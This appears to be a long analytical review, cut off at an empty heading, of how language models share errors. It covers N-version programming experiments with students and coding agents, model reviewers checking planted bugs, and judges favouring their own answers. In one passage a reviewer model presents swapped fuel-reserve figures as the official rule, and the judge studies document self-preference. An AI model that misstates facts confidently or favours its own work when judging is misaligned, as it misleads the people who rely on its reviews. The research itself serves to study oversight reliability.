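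Kohli's questions probably exaggerate the problem. They come from a collection built to study human disagreement, and the answer counted as right is the one most of 100 people chose. If 45 of them chose another answer, a shared "error" may be a defensible reading. Kohli grouped the items by human disagreement and concluded that shared difficulty explains only 7% to 14% of the shortfall on MNLI. But people and models may find different items hard, so this result does not rule out Eckhardt and Lee's difficulty model.

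Weak members also lower the accuracy of a majority vote. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), Chen formed all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On the harder of two question sets, the majority vote scored 10 points below the group's best member on average. When Chen combined only models of similar accuracy, three different models beat three samples from the best model by 2.7 points on average.

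### How much a different developer helps

The 2.7-point gain suggests that model independence helps, but other measurements also suggest that it helps only a little. In Chen's data, the average error correlation was 0.53 for models from the same family and 0.46 for models from different families. On the harder questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different small models when they estimated unknown quantities. Errors were not detectably more correlated in pairs from the same family than in other pairs.

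*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) explains why a lower error correlation may make little difference. The study measured how often two models accept the same false claim, using a simple classifier to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Among the three families with more than one model, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.30, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share was 8.4% for both kinds of pair.

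About half of the original 9.8% would be expected even if the models made errors independently at the same rates. A checker from another family cannot reduce that half unless it is also more accurate. The rate for pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a team learns much more by measuring a particular pair than by knowing who developed the models.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the difference between models by testing how well two models' replies to ordinary prompts compress together, on the theory that text with a shared structure compresses better. They used this measure to pick diverse groups of five from 38 models. By majority vote, these groups gave 11.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, about a tenth fewer than the 12.7 given by other groups of similar accuracy.

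### What multiple-choice questions distort

Many models can choose the same wrong option because the test writer designed it to be tempting. Kim et al. and Goel et al. assume that independent models would spread their errors evenly over the wrong options, so they underestimate how often models would give the same wrong answer by chance. Tieman and Markou instead estimate this rate from the wrong answers that other models gave to the same question.

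In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), Ding compared how often two models chose the same wrong option with the rate expected from their preferences among the options alone. When GPT-4.1 and each of three Claude models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 50% to 71% of the time, against an expected 27% to 38%. Each pair had only 12 to 15 joint errors, and one of the three differences was not statistically significant.

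A stricter baseline is right for deciding whether two models are unusually alike. But the uncorrected rate is more relevant for judging the value of a check, because a checker misled by a tempting answer still approves the error.

Some models also favour particular answer letters. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 48 questions fell from 50% to 29%, though the size of the drop is uncertain with so few questions. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found that letter preference was the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models after overall skill. But that result depended on one very small model, Llama-3.2-1B, so letter preference probably explains little of the agreement between strong models.

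Multiple choice can also hide shared failure, because at least one model in a large group is likely to guess right. Chen tested this with GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. In multiple-choice form, each of the 130 questions was answered correctly by at least one of 52 models. When Chen removed the options and had a panel of five models grade the written answers, every model failed on the same 10 of 79 questions. On competition mathematics problems, which also have no options, all 67 models failed on the same 17 of 330.

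Correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time and every pair is independent, all three could fail together on anywhere from none to a quarter of the questions. For the mathematics problems, a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail on 2.1% of problems, but they all failed on 5.2%.

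Forecasting questions don't have answer options. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters in earlier research. Part of this correlation comes from the events themselves. If three forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated, even if nobody could have done better.

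### Faulty answer keys and other causes

Sometimes the models agree because they are right and the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (Bradley, 2024) examined 37 models' answers on MMLU-Pro, a difficult general-knowledge test. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same answer, which the key marked wrong. In six of the seven, the key was wrong or more than one option was correct.

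Errors in the answer key can also make strong models look more alike than they are. Suppose the key is wrong on 2% of questions and good models choose the correct option on all of them, so they give the same answer and are marked wrong. If two models are both marked wrong on 40% of the test, key errors account for a twentieth of their joint errors. If two stronger models are both marked wrong on only 8%, key errors account for a quarter. Some of the rise in agreement as models become more accurate may therefore come from errors in the key.

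Labelling errors probably do not explain all the agreement. One of the five test sets that Gorbett and colleagues used consists of simple statements, such as comparisons of two numbers, and has almost no labelling errors. The errors in the models' text verdicts correlated at 0.28 on that set, slightly above the average of 0.25 for all five.

Even when models share genuine errors, shared training may not be the cause. Goel and colleagues say they have not established causation, because that would require a way to make a model less similar to another without harming its abilities. Manrique and colleagues found that their models clustered by ability rather than developer, with Claude Opus 4.5 closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the researchers measured similarity by overall agreement, which is bound to group accurate models together.

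The hardest Colombian questions were hard for different reasons. One had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)", and others were ambiguous or depended on a disputed doctrine. Another depended on a court ruling that was probably too recent to be in the models' training data. Two were about a government resolution that the researchers had not included in the prompt, and at most one of the 15 models answered each of these correctly.

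## Experiments with many versions of one program

Two models can make the same error on a multiple-choice test just because the test offers both the same plausible wrong answer. Writing a program involves no such list of answers, and a researcher can run the finished program on a million inputs to see exactly which ones it fails on. Software engineers began comparing the failures of separately written programs in the 1970s to study *N-version programming*, in which several people or teams each write a program from the same specification. A computer then runs all the versions on each input and takes the majority's output.

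The idea is older than electronic computers. In *Software Fault Tolerance*, Avizienis (1990) quotes an 1834 article by Dionysius Lardner, who thought the surest check on a calculation was to have separate people repeat it, preferably by different methods. Avizienis's group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) developed N-version programming. He based it on a "fundamental conjecture" that separate programming efforts would greatly reduce the chance of identical faults.

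By the mid-1980s the Airbus A310 used two programs to control its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Some engineers also proposed using a second version as a test oracle, running both versions on many inputs and accepting the output whenever they agreed, so that nobody had to work out the right answers. This method fails whenever both versions make the same mistake, and letting one AI model approve another's work has the same weakness.

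### Twenty-seven programs by students

The best-known test of the conjecture is an experiment with 27 versions of a missile-defence program, which Knight and Leveson reported in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. The program reads up to 100 radar points, checks 15 conditions, most of them geometric, and decides whether to launch an interceptor. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal without discussing it with each other. Each version then had to pass 200 random tests.

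Knight and Leveson ran the students' accepted programs on a million random cases. For each case, they compared a program's 241 true-or-false results with those of a 28th program, the "gold program", and counted any difference as a failure. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed.

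To find out whether chance could explain this, Knight and Leveson calculated how often joint failures would occur if the versions failed independently. If version i fails on a share pᵢ of the cases, then

P(no version fails) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and P(exactly one fails) is the sum, over all versions, of the probability that this version fails and the others don't. Subtracting both from 1 gives P, the probability that two or more fail on a given case. With n cases, the expected number of joint failures is nP. If K is the number observed, the test statistic is

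z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P)).

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) recalculated the expected number as about 127. The statistic was 100.51, above the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

A large z shows that chance is a very poor explanation for the shared failures, but it doesn't measure how much harm they do, and it gives little evidence of their cause. The calculation assumes that a version is equally likely to fail on every case, and Eckhardt and Lee had shown that unequal difficulty among cases is enough to produce excess joint failures.

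Four students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision that the specification required. Others, when testing whether three points lie on a straight line, checked for an angle of zero at one of the points but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also means a straight line. This omission caused one program to fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first program failed in all 37 of the cases where the second did.

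Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, found that versions could fail together even when their bugs were different, because some special inputs cause trouble in several parts of the program. Counting only identical bugs would therefore underestimate how often the versions fail together.

Bishop names the specification as the main source of shared faults in such experiments, but Knight and Leveson did not think it caused the shared faults in theirs. They had rewritten their specification after an earlier project exposed ambiguities in it. They attributed the shared faults to gaps in the students' knowledge of geometry and numerical analysis.

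### The critics and the reply

Avizienis did not accept that the experiment had tested N-version programming. He described the method as a rigorous process with rules to keep the teams apart, a formal protocol for communication and a coordinating team that answers questions in writing. In his view, Knight and Leveson had measured only "the quality of their casual programming process and their classroom programmers". Three of his former students made similar criticisms, saying that the tests were inadequate, the problem was small and UCLA's own experiments had given different results.

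Knight and Leveson answered these points in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their programs failed on 0.07% of cases on average, while the programs in one of the UCLA experiments had failed on 27%, though possibly on harder cases. They too had handled questions in writing, and every correlated failure involved students from both universities, which were 3,000 miles apart. The UCLA group's latest study had a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left its programmers less room to differ.

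The UCLA group's main evidence was that, of the 82 faults found before acceptance, only one pair was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that a vote compares outputs, so the relevant question is whether programs fail on the same inputs, and the UCLA group had not published a test of that. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues did test it in a NASA study of 20 versions written by 60 programmers at four universities, and they also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently. Their colleagues on the study included John Kelly, a former student of Avizienis and a critic of the 1986 experiment.

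The critics were right that the development process matters to some degree. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) cites a later experiment, *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), as evidence that better training and a stable specification can drastically reduce joint failures. But fewer joint failures do not show that separately written programs fail independently, and that assumption was all Knight and Leveson had rejected. They had said that their result might not extend to other programs.

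### The same experiment with coding agents

Language models have made it cheap to repeat the experiment, which hardly anyone could afford to do with people. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1986 specification to 23 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models worked through five *harnesses*, software that lets a model edit files and run commands. Each model wrote the program in Python, Rust and Pascal, for 69 attempts in all. Of these, 48 passed 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random cases.

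The table compares the two experiments. The figure for student trios comes from Knight and Leveson's counts of how many versions failed together.

| | Students (1986) | Coding agents (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Versions admitted | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per version | 702 | 387 |
| Failures of the worst version | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Cases on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
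| Expected number if independent | 127 | 115 |
| z | 100.5 | 29.2 |
| Average failures of three versions voting | 37 | 131 |

The agents wrote better programs on average, possibly with some help from their training data, since the specification had been public for 40 years. But their joint failures were more serious than the students'. As the last row shows, voting in groups of three cut the students' failures by a factor of about 19, but the agents' only by a factor of three. The agents' joint failures look less serious when compared with the expected number, at 3.7 times that number against about ten times for the students.

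The reason is that the test counts a case once, whether two versions fail on it or 18 do. At most eight student programs failed on the same case. But the counts that Ron and colleagues published imply that 18 of the 48 agent programs all failed on the same 419 of the 429 cases.

These failures come from a mistake in geometry. Two of the 15 conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, which requires finding the smallest circle that contains them. Many agents instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points. The two are the same if the triangle has no angle above 90 degrees, but in a flat triangle the circumcircle can be much larger. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but their circumcircle has a radius of 13. If the given radius is 8, a program with this fault will wrongly report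 that the points don't fit.

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems doubtful for this error, because the requirement to check whether points fit inside a circle is clear enough. The agents seem to have used a familiar formula without checking that it applied. The acceptance tests were unlikely to catch the mistake, since a fault that affects 419 cases in a million has about an 8% chance of appearing in 200 random tests.

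The fault occurred in all three languages and in programs from several developers' models. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 65% of those from the same harness (34 of 52) failed on exactly the same cases. Changing the harness, which usually also meant changing the developer, reduced this share only to 55% (87 of 158).

### What voting removed

Ron and colleagues formed all 17,296 trios of the 48 programs and counted a trio as failing when at least two members failed. The average number of failures fell from 387 per program to 131 per trio. The typical benefit was smaller, because one program accounted for 10,469 failures, over half of the single-program total, and the other two members of a trio could usually outvote it. The share with no failures rose from 56% of single programs to 68% of trios.

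The circumcircle fault, which many programs shared, caused about 157 of the average program's 387 failures, and voting reduced these only to 131. Voting almost eliminated the other 230, which came from mistakes that few programs made.

With 18 of the 48 programs faulty, a trio has a 31% chance of including at least two faulty ones, not much better than the 37.5% chance that a single program is faulty. A vote among all 48 would have given the right answer by 30 to 18.

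Comparing two programs and raising an alarm when they disagree would help more here than voting. If a producer's program has the circumcircle fault, another program chosen at random will also have it 36% of the time (17 of the remaining 47), so the comparison would expose the fault the other 64% of the time. This is close to the two thirds that the multiple-choice data suggested for models from different developers, but this figure rests on a single fault in a single program.

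These results bear on an old disagreement about whether several versions are worth more than one good one. Hatton (1997), in *N-version design versus one good version*, argued that they are and that the extra cost pays for itself in the long run. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, accepted that diverse versions are more reliable, but only "on average". More than half of the agents' programs had no failures to remove, so a vote could only do harm in those cases, but it is difficult to know in advance which programs those are.

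### Twelve models and 224 problems

The result of an experiment with one program can depend heavily on one fault. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, instead used 224 programming-contest problems, having excluded those that nearly all models solved or nearly all failed. Twelve models attempted each problem in five languages with three kinds of prompt, five times for each combination. The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, most of them edge cases such as the largest permitted input.

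A program, or a group of programs voting, counts as correct on a problem only if it passes every test, and its *reliability* is the share of problems on which it is correct. Average reliability rose from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three programs voting and 0.91 for five. To judge whether this is a large gain, Nogueira and colleagues calculated what voting would have achieved if failures were independent. Their measure is

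redundancy effectiveness = (reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (expected reliability under independence − average reliability of the members).

A value of 1 means that voting achieved the whole gain independence would allow, and 0 means that it achieved none. To calculate the expected reliability, they used each program's pass rate to find the chance that a majority would pass a single test, then multiplied these chances over all the tests.

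Suppose one of three programs passes all 30 tests and the other two each fail three. The members' average reliability is then one third. If failures were independent, a majority would pass any one test with probability 0.99 and all 30 with probability 0.74. The actual vote is correct if the two imperfect programs fail different tests and wrong if they both fail even one of the same tests. Because single groups give such extreme results, Nogueira and colleagues summed the actual and expected gains over many groups before dividing one total by the other.

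For five programs the result was 0.44, so voting achieved less than half of the possible gain. Going from three programs to five barely changed that share. The table shows how the result depended on what the five programs had in common.

| Five programs voting | Reliability | Redundancy effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| From one model | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| From at least two models | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| In one language | 0.92 | 0.37 |
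| In at least two languages | 0.91 | 0.44 |
| With one kind of prompt | 0.90 | 0.42 |
| With at least two kinds of prompt | 0.91 | 0.44 |

Using different models reduced the overlap in failures the most, while changing the prompt had almost no effect, even when the researchers asked for an unconventional solution. But groups of programs from a single model were the most reliable, because strong models had more programs that passed the basic tests and so made up more of these groups. The best pairing of two models, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97, while GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. A team that replaces a strong model's extra votes with a weaker model's may therefore reduce the overlap in failures and still get a worse result.

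The reliability levels are less certain than the comparisons. In the study's own counts, only about two thirds of the programs that passed the basic tests also passed all the others, which is hard to reconcile with an average reliability of 0.88. The independence calculation also treats all tests of a program as equally hard, so the shortfall from the gain it predicts includes the effect of varying difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee described.

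Nogueira and colleagues also measured how much the failures of each pair of programs overlapped. If two programs fail F₁ and F₂ of T tests, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average by chance. The score is the number of standard deviations by which the actual overlap exceeds this. It averaged 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases. The researchers conclude that failures become more alike on difficult inputs. However, much of the increase could come from the number of tests alone, because the score's maximum, √(T − 1), rises with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests as ordinary ones.

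The researchers then read about 650 faulty programs from 15 problems. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same fault: they used overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, when the answer depended on how the values were arranged. Programs whose test results look independent can still be based on the same misunderstanding.

### Do stronger models fail in different ways?

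In this experiment, the stronger models' failures overlapped less. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score of any pair, 0.80, compared with 2.40 for the weaker Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek-Coder-V2. This seems to contradict the multiple-choice data, in which stronger models made more similar errors. Goel and colleagues could not explain that trend by question difficulty.

The findings are compatible because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers, while Nogueira and colleagues checked only whether two flawed programs for the same problem failed the same tests, whether or not their wrong outputs matched.

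Weak models often make simple mistakes that cause a program to fail a whole group of tests. On one problem, 254 programs used a method that was too slow for large inputs, and four models wrote 209 of them. The strongest models never made this mistake. They make less common errors, and there is no particular reason for two strong models to fail the same few tests.

Strong models have also stopped making the simple mistakes on multiple-choice tests, but the questions they still get wrong tend to have one especially plausible wrong option. Kim and colleagues suggest that more accurate models choose some wrong answers because those answers are closer to the truth. Manrique and colleagues also attributed many of the shared errors in the Colombian law test to a plausible wrong option.

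The programming data do not show that strong models make independent checkers. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models, and programs from the same strong model still failed on much the same tests. The circumcircle fault also shows that models from several leading developers can choose the same wrong method without being offered it as an option.

### Pairing human and AI programs

If models share blind spots, a model's program might be better paired with one written by a person than with another model's. Almeida and colleagues tested this with thousands of programs that people had submitted to an online contest site before language models were in wide use. They compared these with programs by 14 models for the same three problems. A pair failed a test only if both programs failed it, so the measure suits a checker that flags any disagreement between them.

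The researchers measured the benefit of pairing by dividing the average failure rate of single programs by that of pairs. For the problem called Factovisors, they discarded the worst programs until the average failure rate was one in 100,000. Pairing two human-written programs then reduced the failure rate by a factor of 212, pairing two AI-written programs by a factor of 119, and pairing one of each by a factor of 407. If the programs had failed independently, the factor would have been 100,000.

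On a problem called 3n+1, however, some mixed pairs did better than independence predicts, which Littlewood and Miller's formula allows when each method tends to succeed where the other fails. The input is two numbers, and the program must consider every whole number between them. About 43% of the human programs failed on each of 3,725 test cases, while programs from commercial models failed on only about 2.5%. The 5,000 tests combined first numbers from 1 to 100 with second numbers from 1 to 50, and the first number is larger in 3,725 of these combinations. Many of the human programmers probably assumed that the smaller number would come first.

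The models' training data may have covered this trap, since people have discussed the problem online for years. On another problem, Factors and Factorials, the commercial models did much worse than people on nearly every test, so human programs would be useful partners for the models' programs there. Almeida and colleagues suspect that the models misinterpreted the required output format. But all three problems are short exercises, and programmers who now write code with AI help may share more of the models' mistakes than these earlier programmers did.

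### How the researchers knew what was correct

Every failure count in these experiments depends on an oracle from outside the tested programs. Knight and Leveson used their gold program, which had already run on several million test cases in an earlier project. Ron and colleagues wrote a reference program and checked it with 82 tests, while Nogueira and colleagues took the expected outputs from human-written solutions. Almeida and colleagues ran human and AI programs against a common test suite.

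Comparing the versions only with each other could have missed errors. In 816 of the 17,296 trios of agent programs, all three have the circumcircle fault. When the fault affects the result, they give the same wrong answer about whether the points fit, so anyone relying on their agreement would have no reason to investigate. Knight and Leveson point out that two earlier experiments had this weakness, because the researchers assumed that an output was correct whenever two versions agreed.

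An outside oracle can be wrong too. If the gold program had shared a fault with all 27 student programs, nobody would have noticed, though this would only have strengthened the case against independence. A more awkward example comes from the repeat with coding agents, where the specification does not say whether a program should compare the angle inside or outside a corner. The choice can change the result at the required precision. The reference program used the inside angle, and some Gemini programs used the outside one. Ron and colleagues counted the differences as failures by Gemini, although the specification allowed both readings.

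## Experiments with models as reviewers and judges

In the experiments with many versions of one program, no author saw another's work, but a reviewer sees the work it checks. To measure how much a model catches as a reviewer, researchers give it code or text with known errors.

### Planted bugs and missing rules

Zietsman ran three small experiments, each using five short Python functions with one planted bug per function. A model reviewed each function five times without a specification. Executable specifications aimed at the bugs caught all 15.

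The first experiment used five textbook bugs, including an off-by-one error in pagination and a mistake in the leap-year rule for century years. Claude caught all five in every run, although it was reviewing code from its own model family and had no external reference. The circularity claim therefore fails for bugs like these, and Zietsman narrowed it to errors that a reviewer cannot find using general programming knowledge.

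In the second experiment, each function broke a convention of its field. Claude caught three of these bugs in every run: an insurance premium that assumed 365 days in every year, a flat tax that should have used brackets, and an aircraft maintenance check that waited until both of two limits were reached instead of either one. It caught a mistake about company share options in four runs out of five. It never caught the last bug, in a function that estimated interest rates between two known points using a straight line where bond markets use logarithms. In all five runs, it raised a concern about the order of the input but declared the function correct.

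These results come from a second attempt. In the first, each function had a docstring, a comment describing what the function does, that stated the conventions. Claude could find the bugs by comparing the code with the docstrings, which had accidentally served as a specification. Zietsman then replaced them with neutral descriptions. The first attempt suggests that an external reference can be as short as one sentence, if that sentence is correct.

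The third experiment used four reviewers. One of them, Amazon Q, runs on a version of Claude that Amazon has adapted. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each reviewer caught the bug.

| Planted bug | Claude | Codex (GPT-5.4) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel reserves swapped between jet and piston aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong boundary for the gas industry's day | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
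| External-cause code allowed as the main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong check digit for a ship's number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Wrong electricity charge | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

No reviewer caught the diagnosis error in any of its 20 runs. Medical coding guidelines forbid using a code for an external cause as the main diagnosis, but the function contains no sign of this rule. For the fuel bug, all five of Claude's reviews gave the swapped figures as the official rule, which is worse than missing the bug. Only Gemini caught the bug, probably because its training data covered the rule.

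In 19 of the 20 combinations of reviewer and bug, all five runs had the same result, so running the same reviewer again would have added almost nothing. Of the reviewers from other developers, Codex caught exactly the bugs that Claude caught, and Gemini caught one more.

Five bugs per experiment are too few to estimate a detection rate, and Zietsman chose them to test the hypothesis. The specifications' perfect score means little, because the person who wrote them knew where the bugs were. The reviewers saw only functions with bugs, so the experiments can't show how often they raise false alarms. Amazon Q caught the gas-day bug in all five runs until Zietsman removed an unused line of code that hinted at it. In an early run, Gemini opened the specification files before answering, so Zietsman repeated the test without file access.

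### Reviewers that have the requirement

A written requirement gives the reviewer a rule to check against, but the reviewer can still misapply it. Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models correct solutions to programming exercises and asked whether the code met the exercise description. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, GPT-4o accepted only 52.4% of the correct solutions. When the prompt also asked for an explanation and a repair, it accepted 11.0%.

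A reviewer that rejected every program would fail this test but catch every bug. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) therefore added a faulty version of each program and tested five models. The table shows the models' error rates on HumanEval.

| Reviewer | Correct code rejected (verdict only) | Faulty code accepted (verdict only) | Correct code rejected (with explanation and repair) | Faulty code accepted (with explanation and repair) |
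|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 2.4% | 73.2% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 2.4% | 36.0% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 17.1% | 84.1% | 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 6.7% | 48.8% | 4.9% |

Asking for more detail made the reviewers stricter with both good and bad code. If 10 programs in 100 were faulty, GPT-4o with the short prompt would catch nearly all of them but also reject about 24 correct programs. With the long prompt it would reject about 66 correct programs, so only one rejection in eight would be justified. The rates are not very stable. With the short prompt, GPT-4o rejected 47.6% of the correct solutions in the first study and 26.2% in the second.

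Jin and Chen sorted the reasons given in 4,190 false rejections. In 48% of them the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input on which the code would fail. In 14% it added a requirement that was not in the description, and in 12% it misread the description. Some of these rejections may be defensible, because a description can allow several behaviours and the benchmark treats only one solution as the standard.

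The circularity claim is about the opposite mistake, approving faulty code. The three commercial models approved fewer than 9% of the faulty programs on HumanEval. But these were planted faults, and many were simple, such as a wrong operator. They resemble Zietsman's textbook bugs more than bugs caused by a misreading that producer and reviewer share. Jin and Chen also didn't test reviewers without the requirement, so their results don't show how much the requirement helped.

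A different prompt reduced the false rejections. In the 2025 study, Jin and Chen asked the models to describe the requirement, separately describe what the code did, and then compare the two. GPT-4o's acceptance of correct HumanEval solutions rose from 52.4% to 85.4%, though Claude's stayed at 78%. The new prompt may also have made GPT-4o more likely to accept buggy code, which the study could not detect because it included no faulty programs.

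Running the code gave a more dependable improvement. When a reviewer rejected a program and proposed a repair, Jin and Chen ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote. They overturned the rejection if the original passed and the repair either changed nothing or broke something. The average false rejection rate on HumanEval fell from 54.8% to 16.3% across the five models, but four of the five accepted slightly more of the faulty programs. The conditions were favourable because a benchmark's correct solutions are bound to pass its tests. Few teams have tests that good for new code.

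### Judges that favour their own output

A model might also be lenient toward work that resembles its own. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then choose between pairs of summaries. Each model tended to choose its own. For any two models, the rates at which each preferred its own summaries to the other's added up to more than 100%, so quality alone could not explain both rates.

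GPT-4 could pick out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. When Panickssery and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better, the models' preference for those summaries grew roughly in proportion. This suggests that recognition causes the preference, but the researchers did not consider it proof.

Summaries have no right answer, so it is hard to tell whether a model that prefers its own is biased or has correctly judged it to be better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions in mathematics, general knowledge and programming that had known answers. Eleven judge models compared their own answers with those of seven other models. In mathematics, among pairs with exactly one right answer, when Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answer, that answer was right about 97% of the time. But when its own answer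 was wrong, it still preferred it 86% of the time. Stronger models generally preferred their own wrong answers more often than weaker models did, and reasoning at length before the verdict made this less frequent.

The 86% may reflect favouritism, or it may arise because a judge is least able to recognise a right answer on the questions it gets wrong itself. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) separated the two explanations in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, authorship made no difference.

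Some of Roytburg and colleagues' data came from *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used a panel of other models to decide which of two open-ended answers was better. Qwen2.5-7B favoured its own answer with an average probability of 37.6% when that answer was the worse one. It favoured other models' worse answers almost as strongly, so only 4.9 percentage points counted as self-preference. For Gemma-2-9B, 22.9 of 43.5 points did. Across the four earlier studies that Roytburg and colleagues re-examined, about half of the results stayed statistically significant.

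Judges therefore approve many of their own mistakes because they cannot tell that the answers are wrong, which is also why they approve other models' mistakes. Hiding which model wrote an answer would not help with this.

Related models can still give each other an advantage. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) collected 9,312 verdicts from four model families on each other's answers. Qwen's judge gave Qwen's answers 62% support, while judges from the other families gave them 54%, because the answers were good. The gap of nearly 8 points is therefore a better measure of bias than the 62% alone. This gap ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma, and it persisted when Awuni and colleagues controlled for the ratings of people who didn't know which model had written each answer.

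Familiar wording explains part of the effect. The judges gave each token (a piece of a word) about twice the probability when the text came from their own family, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated bias by 61%. Answer order was a bigger problem, since swapping the answers reversed the verdict in 55.4% of comparisons. In another study, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the gap between ten judges' ratings of their own work and other models' work was no longer significant after adjusting for quality.

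### Models correcting their own work

If a model cannot tell that its answer is wrong, asking it to check again should achieve little. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) summarises early evidence for this. Huang and colleagues found in 2024 that language models could not correct their own reasoning without external feedback and that trying could make the answers worse. Kamoi and colleagues surveyed the research the same year and found no cases of prompted models successfully correcting themselves using their own feedback, except on tasks unusually well suited to self-correction.

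Sometimes, however, a model is able to correct an error but does not. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how models handled the same error in their own output and in text from someone else, and found that they were on average 64.5% less successful at correcting it in their own. Forcing the models to continue with a word that signals a correction reduced this shortfall by 89.3%. The paper suggests that the shortfall arises because the models' training data contained few examples of writers noticing and correcting their own mistakes.

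Newer models check their work as they answer, which leaves fewer errors for a separate self-review to find. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 family, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families.

Starting a new session might help if models overlook errors because the errors are in their own output. *Cross-Context Review* reported that it did help, but *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026), a later paper by the same author, excluded one run of doubtful origin and no longer found a significant difference. The experiment used 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude caught 28.3% of the errors when it reviewed the work in the original conversation and 27.1% in a new one, where fewer of its findings were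 false alarms. Reviewing a second time in the same conversation was significantly worse than reviewing in a new one. GPT-5.4 caught 39.8% of the errors.

Two reviews by Claude in new sessions together caught 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 caught 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than from pairing different models.

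The mixed pair, Claude and GPT-5.4, also missed the same errors more often than they would have if their misses were independent. Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 missed 86, so independent misses would have overlapped on about 54 errors. They overlapped on 65, a correlation of about 0.3. Song matched findings to errors with an automatic score and did not check the matches by hand. The score relied partly on Korean keywords, and many of Claude's reviews were in English, so it may have undercounted the errors Claude found.

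GPT-5.4's detection rate was 38.4% when it received the original request along with the finished work, no higher than when it received the work alone. This is some evidence against the view that a reviewer mainly needs the requirement. However, many of the planted errors were factual mistakes or inconsistencies, which a reviewer can find without knowing what the user asked for.

### Reviews that fixed real errors

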